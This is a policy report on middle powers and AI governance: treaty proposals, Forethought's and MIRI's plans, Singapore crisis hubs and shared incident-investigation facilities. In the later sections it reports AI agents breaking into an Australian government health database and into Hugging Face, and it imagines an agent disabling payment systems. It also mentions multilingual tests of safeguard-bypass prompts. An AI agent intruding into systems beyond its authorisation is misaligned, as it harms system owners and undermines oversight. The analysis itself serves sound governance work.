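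Automated research matters because it can turn the same lag in time into a much larger gap in capabilities. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with the second always six months behind. If capabilities double every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64.

The conclusion is weaker if followers can copy the leader. Spies or publicly available AI models could shorten China's lag just as the American lead became most valuable. Nobody yet knows, also, whether AI research will speed up as sharply as the model assumes.

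Under the model's assumptions, a middle power can neither win the race nor stop it alone. It may ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning, which the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower must win without a devastating war, keep control of its own AI, and leave its ally alone when nothing compels it to. If a government gave each of these an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones had gone well, it would expect the wager to succeed only about half the time.

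Many governments are already making a milder version of this bet. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, recommends aligning with one of the AI superpowers as one of four ways to gain more control over the technology. Alignment can be sensible if AI becomes an important but ordinary industry, though it looks much worse if the winner will no longer need allies.

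### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The treaty is meant as an alternative to the wager. Its members would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. They would accept inspections and limits on AI research, then pressure all non-members to join.

The first form of pressure is trade. Members would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, since both limit trade in certain goods with non-members.

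Penalties would then rise with the danger of the research:

1. Members tighten their export controls.
2. They impose sanctions on particular targets.
3. They extend these to broad embargoes.
4. They isolate the offender economically.

In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence, because the treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This would greatly stretch existing law. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but far fewer would count an AI training run as one. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so a strike on either could start the kind of war the treaty aims to prevent.

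The members would agree in advance on red lines and on how they would escalate together after each breach, so that outsiders knew what to expect and could not single out one member for revenge. A fixed response could be dangerous in a crisis, though. If an AI agent were disabling payment systems and investigators wrongly traced it to a Chinese laboratory, the members would punish China before anyone could correct the mistake. The drafters could reduce this risk by tying penalties to research that inspectors had confirmed and leaving incidents to negotiation.

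The measures would apply only once the signatories represented at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Early members would therefore risk little, and the group would not antagonise a superpower while the group was still weak. Once the treaty was in force, each new member would leave the countries outside it worse off. The drafters hope that a superpower might eventually join to put its rival at a disadvantage, after which the last holdouts would have to follow.

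The population threshold is hard to meet without India. The nine middle powers on Chatham House's list have about 21% of the world's people, but only about 3% if India is excluded. They produce about 16% of world output at market exchange rates, and adding France and Japan would bring that above 20%. A coalition without India, the United States and China could still qualify, but it would need something like the whole EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and Japan.

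India could therefore demand large concessions in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar condition, and after the United States withdrew, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India has so far avoided commitments of this kind, and it belongs to Pax Silica.

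The plan depends on enough governments coming to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival before the superpowers believe they can build it. The drafters acknowledge that a superpower expecting total victory within a year might accept even complete economic isolation, leaving the coalition with only more extreme measures.

### Forethought's bargain with Washington

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has a similar fear but gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centres, and thinks the United States could end up producing, for example, 99% of the world's output. But it considers the contest with China open, so it thinks Washington needs its allies now. It advises liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European states, to help the United States in return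 for continued access to the best AI and other new technologies.

Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. A company that wants to profit from AI also needs factories, workers, expertise and customers, and most of those are outside the United States. If AI developers compete on price, much of the profit could go to the owners of these other things. But this depends both on developers having rivals, since a single developer could charge far more, and on foreign workers and factories keeping their value, which cheap robots could reduce.

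Forethought wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. It suggests several ways to get this:

- They could host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, which would also strengthen the companies in disputes with their own government.
- They could use AI widely and invest in the developers, so that a cut-off would be costly for the companies.
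- They could support American foreign policy.
- They could build a real alternative in China, and ultimately threaten to sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States.

Forethought admits that the last suggestion is far outside what governments would consider today. It later makes a still more extreme one, that allies demand kill switches on American data centres so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access once it no longer needed their help.

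The second stage is a back-up in case the allies fall behind. If the United States were heading for total dominance, the allies would first ask for a pause or slowdown, which Washington might refuse. They would also ask the United States to build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, though the country could still become as rich as it liked.

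Forethought acknowledges that this would be difficult. The promise would bind only if the American government could not retrain the system, switch it off or build another to replace it. The government would have to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently, and Forethought thinks Americans might find the idea insane. To confirm the promise, inspectors would have to judge whether all the people and other AIs in the country could ever overpower the system, because examining how developers trained it would not be enough.

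The more practical first stage depends on Washington believing that it needs its allies and that they might turn to China. The export-control order of June 2026 is discouraging because it cut off allied users without exempting the countries that supply the chip industry, and there is no public sign that any of those countries threatened to respond. The cut-off was too short for anyone to consider changing sides. A longer one would better test the threat to turn to China, but the Netherlands would find that threat hard to carry out because ASML's machines contain American technology.

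Forethought's plan could also intensify the AI race, the danger that the treaty plan's drafters fear most. Allies might speed up the race by helping the United States, and a government that learned how much was at stake might join in. Forethought lists this among the drawbacks, along with a higher risk of war in a world of several powers. But it also argues that stronger middle powers would mean there was no single point of failure if American democracy broke down, and might press both superpowers to slow reckless development.

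### A draft that begins with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, proposes an agreement to halt the advance of AI until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China, the two governments that middle powers find hardest to influence, would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The Council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

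The draft prohibits training an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The highest public estimate of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more than 900 times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and 16 H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the upper limit. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because those could make small runs dangerous.

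Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other states to join because of the two countries' influence. Those that joined would receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused would face sanctions.

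MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, including procedures for settling disputes, amending the agreement and leaving it. As a last resort, states could conduct limited cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI and the middle-power treaty's drafters therefore agree on more than their starting points suggest. The drafters name six of MIRI's articles as a possible basis for their own inspections.

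MIRI's draft agreement depends on the United States and China both concluding that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet. They want a text ready in advance, as negotiators had for the Kigali Amendment. A frightening AI incident might change both governments' minds within days, which is too little time to write fifteen articles.

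A middle power would have a weak position in such a negotiation unless it had already organised. The Netherlands might get a seat on the Council because of ASML. Canada has less to offer on chips and would probably have to accept rules that others wrote, much as countries outside the main talks did after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Dependence on governments and companies

Critics doubt that middle powers are independent enough for these plans. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the foreign affairs columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make matters worse. He wrote this after Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, a summit he called "inconsequential and chilling".

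Brookings accepts that no middle power can match the two leaders alone but thinks middle powers can preserve real choices by working together. Canada's situation shows how difficult this is. McLauchlan cites an estimate that roughly 80% of Canadian internet traffic passes through the United States, and the planned data cable to Europe will take years to build. Carney's government treats this dependence as the reason to find partners. After only a few months of announcements, it is too early to tell whether the partnerships will reduce the dependence faster than AI increases it.

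Middle powers could try to end their dependence by building frontier models together. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Divided among the G7 countries other than the United States, that would be about 0.6% of their combined output each year. They could afford it, but $125 billion a year is less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Forethought advises against trying because it doubts that allies could catch up.

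In the Fortune article *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) objects instead that middle powers are seeking influence among states when private companies increasingly hold it. Her evidence is that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual output and above Japan's. The comparison is misleading because market value reflects profits investors expect over many years, while national output measures a single year. Unlike Nvidia, Germany can also raise taxes and pass laws.

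Her examples from AI are stronger. Governments increasingly use private models for intelligence and military planning, and companies detect attacks that states once had to find for themselves. But Anthropic's compliance with the American order in June suggests that the companies' power has limits. A middle power therefore needs agreements with the developers as well as with Washington, since either could refuse to share evidence.

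### Separate deals and retaliation

Even governments that agree on a common aim may be tempted to settle on their own. Suppose ten suppliers agree to hold out together for access to American AI, and their threat works only if all ten keep to it. Each would gain 10 units if they succeeded and nothing if they failed. Washington offers any supplier that leaves a separate deal worth 6 units. Staying then makes sense for a supplier only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other nine will hold out.

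If a member is 95% sure that each of the nine others will stay, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all nine stay is about 63%, which makes staying just worthwhile. If it is only 90% sure of each, the chance falls to 39%, and it should take the deal. A small loss of confidence could therefore break up the whole group.

The treaty's drafters have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In this example, a penalty of 3 would lower the required chance from 60% to 30%, and even the less confident supplier would stay. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and governments may hesitate to sign a treaty that punishes leaving so heavily. The drafters concede that the coalition would ultimately depend on members sharing a deep concern about superintelligence.

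Carney's own diplomacy shows a strong temptation to make separate deals. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit some Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, while China reduced its barriers to Canadian canola, an oilseed. IntelliNews' *Carney leads middle power coalition drive as CANZUK gains traction* cites analysts who think the deal could undermine discipline in a coalition. The deal is legitimate under variable geometry because it had nothing to do with AI. A treaty that required members to restrict trade with China would leave much less room for such deals.

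The same article reports a Council on Foreign Relations argument that a formal club of middle powers would speed up the break-up of the liberal international order. This is a weak objection to Carney, who proposes no such club, but a much stronger one to the treaty, whose members would divide the world economy into two camps until others joined.

Retaliation would probably begin long before a treaty took effect. Canada is already in a trade war with the United States, which has put 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Washington could also restrict chips, technology or military support. A ban on AI services from outside the coalition would also hurt members, because their own hospitals and businesses would lose access to American models. The treaty would spread these losses among its members, but Washington can choose its targets, and compensation might not arrive before an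 election.

The Maclean's article *Mark Carney's middle power gambit can't save Canada* (2026) calls a middle-power bloc elegant in theory but practically impossible. That seems too strong for limited projects, since Canada and Germany have already funded one together, but it fairly describes the treaty's prospects today. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observes that middle powers still have to work out how to cooperate, and nobody has settled who should organise them. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) supports Britain helping.

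### When a bloc would have leverage

How much a bloc could achieve depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment sort the possibilities by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or freely available alternatives.

| Carnegie scenario | Progress | Gap | What a bloc could bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|
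| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chip supplies, while the leader still needs them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Chip supplies and markets, with years to negotiate |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Cooperation in policing many developers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Common rules and a shared market |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has good reason to restrict them. Supply-chain leverage is most useful here. A bloc of chip suppliers could demand access, or a place in crisis talks, because the leader would need more and more chips. But the bloc would have to act early, since a ban on chipmaking equipment works slowly and the leader might soon no longer need the bloc. Both the treaty's drafters and Forethought are mainly planning for this world.

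Slower AI progress would give a bloc its best chance. In Tiered Access, governments would still want the leading models badly enough to organise, but they would have time to build institutions and to replace a member that left. American companies would also want foreign customers for longer.

If the gap is small, a government that threatens to withhold chips gains little access that it could not get from an open model. Transform or Die still implies that middle powers would matter in a crisis, but for a different reason. Dangerous systems could come from dozens of countries, so Washington and Beijing could not settle an incident without other governments to search data centres and enforce limits. The treaty would also be much harder to enforce, because its members would have to watch far more developers.

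In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete and even lead in using advanced AI. Adopt for Advantage comes closest to their advice. Under Adopt for Advantage, a bloc would resemble an ordinary trade partnership, and Canada's agreements with Germany and the EU would suit it well.

The evidence from 2026 supports more than one scenario. Open-weight models lagged by four months early in the year, which suggests a small gap. Yet the US government treated a lead of that size as worth protecting when it cut off foreign users in June. Four months may matter for a cyber weapon, because an attacker only needs to stay ahead until defenders repair their software.

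## Singapore and the proposal for regional crisis hubs

A regional crisis hub would be a permanent centre through which the states of one region could warn one another when an AI system goes wrong and coordinate their response. States might agree to this even if they cannot agree on a treaty. Singapore is the usual candidate for an Asian hub. It has good relations with both the United States and China, tests AI models with other governments and hosts the cyber response team of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). But the proposal is still only an outline, no government appears to have offered to fund a hub, and ASEAN is putting the secretariat of its AI safety network in Kuala Lumpur.

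### Why Singapore is the usual candidate

Singapore lets American warships and military aircraft use its bases, and it has free-trade agreements with both the United States and China. It hosted the first meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. In most years, American and Chinese defence officials attend the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, but they do not always hold talks there. In June 2023, a few months after the balloon incident, China's defence minister shook Lloyd Austin's hand at dinner but refused a formal meeting. Austin met the minister's successor at the same conference a year later.

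Singapore's work on AI has mostly consisted of bringing scientists together. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from eleven countries met there and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on AI safety. Some worked for American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and others for Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The Singapore Consensus sorts the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The researchers looked for subjects on which rivals could cooperate without giving away a commercial advantage.

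A second meeting, in May 2026, updated the list. Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, the resilience of society, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It calls for two things a crisis team would need, shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and ways to identify AI agents so that investigators can trace what they did. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including two that a crisis team would also need, keeping records that others can audit and being able to interrupt a running agent.

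The contributors in 2026 included people from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The list also includes a research institute under China's industry ministry, but nobody from the US government. Chinese experts took part although Singapore is a member of Pax Silica. The contributors spoke only for themselves, and Casper and Mindermann describe the result as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

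Singapore's other asset is the ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, which opened there in October 2024 after talks that began in 2020. The Star's *Asean emergency response team aims to counter regional threats* (2024) describes its purpose as exchanging intelligence quickly so that essential services can keep running during a cyberattack. In the Ha Noi Digital Declaration, ASEAN (2026) also wants the team to support joint incident response. The team is Southeast Asia's closest equivalent to a working hub, although its field is cybersecurity.

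### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's AI safety institute has led joint tests for the international network that Britain now coordinates. A test in early 2025 examined whether models' safeguards work in different languages. All of the network's founding members except the United States took part.

The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, as did people who knew the languages.

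The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some kinds of harm, than others. The automated grader's reliability also varied. In a crisis, two governments could therefore give the same model the same test and still disagree about whether its answers were dangerous, a problem much better discovered in a routine exercise. A Southeast Asian hub would also have to prepare for languages beyond the ten tested, including Thai and Vietnamese.

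In a later joint test of AI agents, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

AI Safety Asia (2026), an organisation that works with officials and researchers across the region, argues that such tests not only measure models but also build enough trust for regulators to call one another, compare what they are seeing and verify it before a dispute escalates. This is plausible, because people who have spent months agreeing on a grading scheme will know whom to ask about a strange result. But there seems to be no published case of officials using these contacts in an emergency. The contacts are also between testers, who cannot close a port or promise restraint. The language test created no contacts in Washington or Beijing, because neither government took part.

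### From New Delhi to Dalian

AI Safety Asia held a session on "AI crisis diplomacy" at the New Delhi summit on 17 February 2026. The registration form, *AI Crisis Diplomacy* (2026), describes a closed 55-minute meeting. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's media and technology regulator.

They discussed three situations: a deepfake that damages relations between two countries before anyone can expose it, an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads across borders, and an autonomous system that runs infrastructure in one country from servers in a second and harms a third. AI Safety Asia concluded that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis but lack working channels between the people who evaluate AI systems. In a funding proposal, it had planned two or three private calls with interested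 governments afterwards and a short confidential memo, so any commitment a government made may not be public.

The organisation's published account of the session does not mention a response centre. That idea came up three days later at a session organised by AI Safety Connect, where Russell also spoke, along with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. Digital Watch lists an international incident-response centre among the proposals, along with open incident reporting and free safety tools. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) describes the session's broader subject as how developing countries could shape AI rules together instead of just accepting them. The centre seems to have no proposed host, budget or legal mandate.

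AI Safety Asia and Chatham House then planned a tabletop exercise in Geneva for 7 July 2026. One group would represent ASEAN and the other the EU, Britain and Canada, and both would face an AI-enabled disruption of world shipping. The format suits the hub idea because each group would have to work out how to communicate with the other as well as how to respond at home. There seems to be no public account of how the exercise went or what recommendations it produced.

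A similar exercise in Dalian, in northeastern China, on 24 August did produce public findings. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, a policy network of officials, business people and academics, hosted it during a meeting of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, and AI Safety Asia ran it. According to Luo and Miailhe (2026), about forty people from a dozen economies worked in two groups through a simulated disruption to regional shipping over three rounds. In each round, every participant recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause.

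Participants' concern and the damage they expected rose sharply from the second round, while their understanding of the cause stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that if a response plan requires a confirmed cause, the response will start too late. Participants also had no agreed way to classify an AI incident, and they improvised their cooperation across borders because nobody had set up a channel. The disruption turned out to be an accident caused by the systems' combined effects, although each system had done what its operator intended.

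The timing is weak evidence, because the participants would have understood the cause sooner if the organisers had revealed it in the first round. The stronger evidence is that both groups separately asked for a channel, agreed in advance, between technical staff and trade officials. The exercise also took place in China on the sidelines of a meeting of governments, which suggests that Beijing does not object to the subject.

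### Who has proposed a hub

The closest published idea to a hub is in *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), by the Future Society, an AI policy organisation. The paper sets out six pillars for sharing information about AI risks and responding to them across borders. It calls for the infrastructure to be distributed internationally, which could mean a set of linked regional centres, though that is not quite the same as proposing one in Singapore.

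Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, look for thresholds that would separate incidents needing cross-border help from those one country can handle. Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, explains that there is so little preparation because it benefits everyone a little, but whoever pays for it bears the whole cost. Mengesha suggests standing venues for coordination and an exchange of notes in which organisations tell each other in advance what they would do after a given warning.

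Some proposals are less ambitious than regional crisis hubs or have a wider scope. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, considers binding agreements unlikely soon in Latin America and recommends gradual, non-binding steps there. Its general recommendations include shared categories of risk, also non-binding. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN in September 2026 that countries needed common rules and testing standards and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). That institution would be global rather than regional.

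One argument for hubs is that they reduce the number of direct lines states need. ASEAN's eleven members would need 55 lines to connect each member to every other. If the network also included the 27 EU members, Britain and Canada, the forty states would need 780. With two regional hubs, they would need only 41, one from each state to its hub and one between the hubs. However, a failure at one hub could cut off a whole region.

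### A shipping disruption, hour by hour

Suppose Singapore hosts a crisis hub for ASEAN and Europe has a similar one. At six in the morning, AI agents that shipping lines use to book berths start cancelling and rebooking them at ports in Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam. Ships begin to queue. Some agents run on American models and some on Chinese ones, and nobody knows whether this is an attack.

| Singapore time | What happens | Who decides |
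|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Port operators report the trouble to their national agencies | Each operator |
| 07:00 | National agencies tell the hub what failed, when and which AI systems were involved | Each government |
| 08:00 | The hub sees the same pattern in three countries and opens an incident, cause unknown | The hub's duty officer |
| 09:00 | The hub asks shipping lines and AI developers to keep their logs and look for unusual activity | The companies, unless a law requires it |
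| 10:00 | The European hub reports similar trouble in Rotterdam | The two duty officers |
| 12:00 | Ports tell shipping lines to book by hand | National governments |
| 14:00 | The hub sends Washington and Beijing the same technical summary | The members, under a rule agreed beforehand |
| 06:00 next day | Specialists report that the agents were probably reacting to one another | Each government, which can accept or reject the finding |

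Coincidental failures make the choice at 08:00 difficult. Suppose each of the eleven members has an ordinary booking failure on one day in twenty, independently of the others. Two or more would then have failures on the same day about 37 times a year, so a rule that two reports open an incident would produce a false alarm roughly every ten days. Requiring three reports would cut false alarms to five or six a year, but the hub might lose an hour waiting for the third.

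The World Health Organization, one of the models Gomez (2026) considers, uses questions instead of a count. A government must report a health event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The shipping disruption would qualify almost immediately. But the health rules give a government up to 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, and this incident could be over by then.

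The same difficulty arose in European tabletop exercises. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, one of the main points of discussion was when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a routine problem. A hub could avoid some of this argument by setting a low threshold for opening an incident and letting governments decide whether to call it a crisis.

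By mid-morning, the hub could confirm that several countries had the same problem, but not who was responsible. It would confirm the two separately, and its staff should not guess who was responsible. Duty officers and companies would exchange times, symptoms and technical details, while only foreign ministries would discuss blame. If a port official told a reporter that a Chinese model had caused the queues, Beijing might stop cooperating before anyone had checked the claim.

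Time zones also make equal treatment difficult. A message sent from Singapore at 14:00 reaches Beijing in the middle of the working day and Washington at 02:00 in summer. The hub would need a named American contact who is awake at that hour. Otherwise, Chinese officials could have most of a day to respond before their American counterparts had read the summary.

With a hub, several ports could switch to manual booking within the same hour, instead of each one pushing its ships towards the next. The hub would not give orders at any stage. Port authorities already have the power to make shipping lines book by hand, and governments are unlikely to transfer that power to the hub.

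### What founders would have to choose

The cheapest hub would add an AI desk to the existing cyber team in Singapore. A stronger one would need a new organisation.

| Choice | Modest hub | Stronger hub |
|---|---|---|
| Members | ASEAN's eleven states | ASEAN with partners such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and India |
| Legal mandate | A ministers' declaration | A treaty with a duty to report |
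| Staff | Duty officers on loan from national agencies | Permanent specialists who can test models |
| Secure lines | Encrypted calls | A separate network that works if the internet fails |
| Company links | Voluntary contacts | Reporting as a condition of doing business |

A wider membership would bring in countries with more technical staff. Japan and South Korea have AI safety institutes, and India has a large software industry. But the other members would have to trust each new government with information about weaknesses in their ports.

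ASEAN's disaster centre in Jakarta shows that member states can accept a regional body with a legal mandate if they keep control within their own borders. A binding agreement on disaster management provides for the centre, which shares information and coordinates help after earthquakes and storms. Under the agreement, outside help comes only if the affected state asks for it or consents. An AI hub could work the same way, with a duty to report but no right to intervene.

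A small office costs more to staff if it must operate day and night. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and probably five or six once they take holidays and attend training. A desk with one cyber analyst and one AI specialist always on duty would therefore need about eleven people. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI security institutes to have formal roles in crisis response, which would be one way to find the specialists.

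Secure lines have to protect callers from impostors as well as eavesdroppers. If deepfakes were part of the incident, a duty officer could not rely on a familiar voice. Code words that officials exchanged in person would help and cost almost nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, is working on a more robust option called CATALINK, a communications system that it hopes could help prevent conflict.

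The most urgent choice is probably how the hubs would link to AI companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health database. In October ministers from Singapore and other countries met privately with Anthropic and OpenAI and asked for faster reporting, as Nicolas Ng (2026) reported in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, wanted details from companies in real time, according to Chee (2026) in *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) adds that the governments also wanted early warning of future threats.

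The day after the talks with the companies became public, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. This gives Singapore contacts at one major developer. Other ASEAN members would benefit only if Singapore could share what it learned, so a hub's own agreements with companies would need to allow sharing.

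### Whether ASEAN could run a hub

ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, which would be much too slow for the timetable above. If eleven governments had to approve opening each incident, one absent minister could delay the decision. But the governments would need consensus only once, when they wrote the rules. After that, the duty officer could open incidents and call other hubs without their approval. Chatham House makes a similar point about international organisations, which can prepare procedures and use them in a crisis without waiting for states to agree. It gives the Financial Stability Board and the UN's technology office as examples.

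The members might still struggle to agree on the rules. Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members, fought along their border in 2025. In November 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general warned that their ceasefire could collapse, according to The Star's *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes* (2026). Neither government would want the other to learn which of its ports had stopped working. The hub could withhold the reporting country's name and send members only the symptoms, but the region has so few large ports that neighbours could often guess the country.

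Governments are cautious about sharing information even in calmer times. The Lowy Institute's *Multialignment* notes that Southeast Asian states have left most serious cyber incidents unattributed. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, warns that a regional system for handling false information in a crisis could itself cause friction unless members limit how others use their data. These are good reasons for a hub to collect less. In the shipping example, the hub needs records of when the bookings failed and which agents made them, but not of what was in the containers or what an intelligence service suspects.

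A stronger objection is that a hub could duplicate the work of other regional bodies. ASEAN already has a cyber team in Singapore and a disaster centre in Jakarta, and its leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports that Malaysia will host the network's staff. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes a voluntary, non-binding body that will share knowledge and coordinate research. A hub should make it clear whom to call, but a fourth centre could leave a port official unsure.

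However, none of the three quite covers the Dalian scenario. The cyber team deals with attacks, and the Dalian scenario did not involve one. The disaster centre deals mainly with natural disasters, and the safety network's published tasks do not include emergencies. ASEAN could fill the gap without a new building by letting the cyber team accept reports of AI malfunctions and having the network in Kuala Lumpur supply specialists.

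The proposal's most serious weakness is that ASEAN includes neither of the countries that build most frontier models. A hub could record what was happening in its ports, but the developers would hold much of the evidence about why, and their governments could forbid them to share it. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users. With an open-weight model, a hub may have nobody to contact. In RAND's exercise, the arrival of such a model removed the players' influence over the first developer.

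Washington and Beijing might also prefer to talk without a hub. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, discuss the planned incident line, which American officials announced before Trump and Xi met in September. If it works, neither government will need Singapore to pass messages between them. But the line would not help Vietnam or Malaysia, whose ports could be at a standstill while the two larger powers talked.

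A hub is therefore more useful to Southeast Asian states for helping themselves than for mediating between the great powers. One would have been useful in January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it separately, within about a day of each other. Just Security calls this an easy case, since such images of children are illegal everywhere, and points out that the international response still failed.

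Singapore will have a chance to make a proposal when it chairs ASEAN in 2027, but the AI plans it has announced for that year are mostly about business. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026) lists shared AI tools for companies and easier movement of data across borders. Those plans date from June, before the October talks with the developers. Tan Kiat How of the digital ministry has since said that Singapore "cannot wait for others to tell us" about AI threats (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). As chair, Singapore could start by asking each member for one telephone number that somebody will answer at night, then test the numbers with unannounced calls.

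## Shared facilities for investigating incidents and monitoring AI

A duty officer in Singapore might learn within hours that ports in three countries had stopped taking bookings, but not why. A shared facility could investigate the cause if the United States and China, or at least most other governments, believed its findings. There seems to be no published design for such a facility. The closest models are the laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons inspectors and the network that detects nuclear tests. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, is the best test of what an AI version would need.

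A shared facility could investigate incidents, monitor AI systems, or both. Investigators need deep access to a few systems for a few weeks after an incident, while a monitoring centre needs much shallower access to many systems all the time. A government that would open its records after a disaster might refuse to have its data centres watched every day.

### What an investigator needs

If an AI agent were disabling payment systems, as in the earlier example, investigators would want six kinds of record.

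| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' logs | What the agent did and when | Banks and payment companies |
| Agent transcripts | Each action, and any reasoning the model wrote down | The developer or whoever ran the agent |
| Model version | Whether the same model repeats the behaviour | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
| Instructions and tools | What somebody asked the agent to do | Whoever ran the agent |
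| Network records | Which servers the agent used | Cloud and telecoms companies |
| Chip usage | How many copies ran, where and for how long | Data centre operators |

The agent's instructions matter most politically because they show whether somebody deliberately told it to attack banks, or told it to check invoices and it malfunctioned. But the person who wrote the instructions may have good reason to delete them.

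If the model were American, Washington could probably get these records sooner than anyone else. Beijing would see only what Washington chose to release, so it could not tell an honest finding of malfunction from a cover story. Washington would have the same difficulty with a Chinese inquiry. Leaving the investigation to the developer would not help much. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) found that the experts surveyed trusted companies less than any other group involved in governing AI, although companies have the essential technical knowledge.

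### What Chatham House recommends

Chatham House lists forensics among the capabilities that governments and developers should build, but says much more about joint attribution, rapid-response teams and outside monitoring.

In joint attribution, governments share intelligence, investigate together and announce the result together. Chatham House's example is a cyber threat that Britain and the EU jointly attributed to Russia in December 2024. The attribution sent a strong political signal, but Britain and the EU did not need Russia to agree. In a crisis between Washington and Beijing, a joint finding by American allies could harden China's position. Chatham House accepts that an attribution will rarely convince everybody, and calls for independent sources of evidence.

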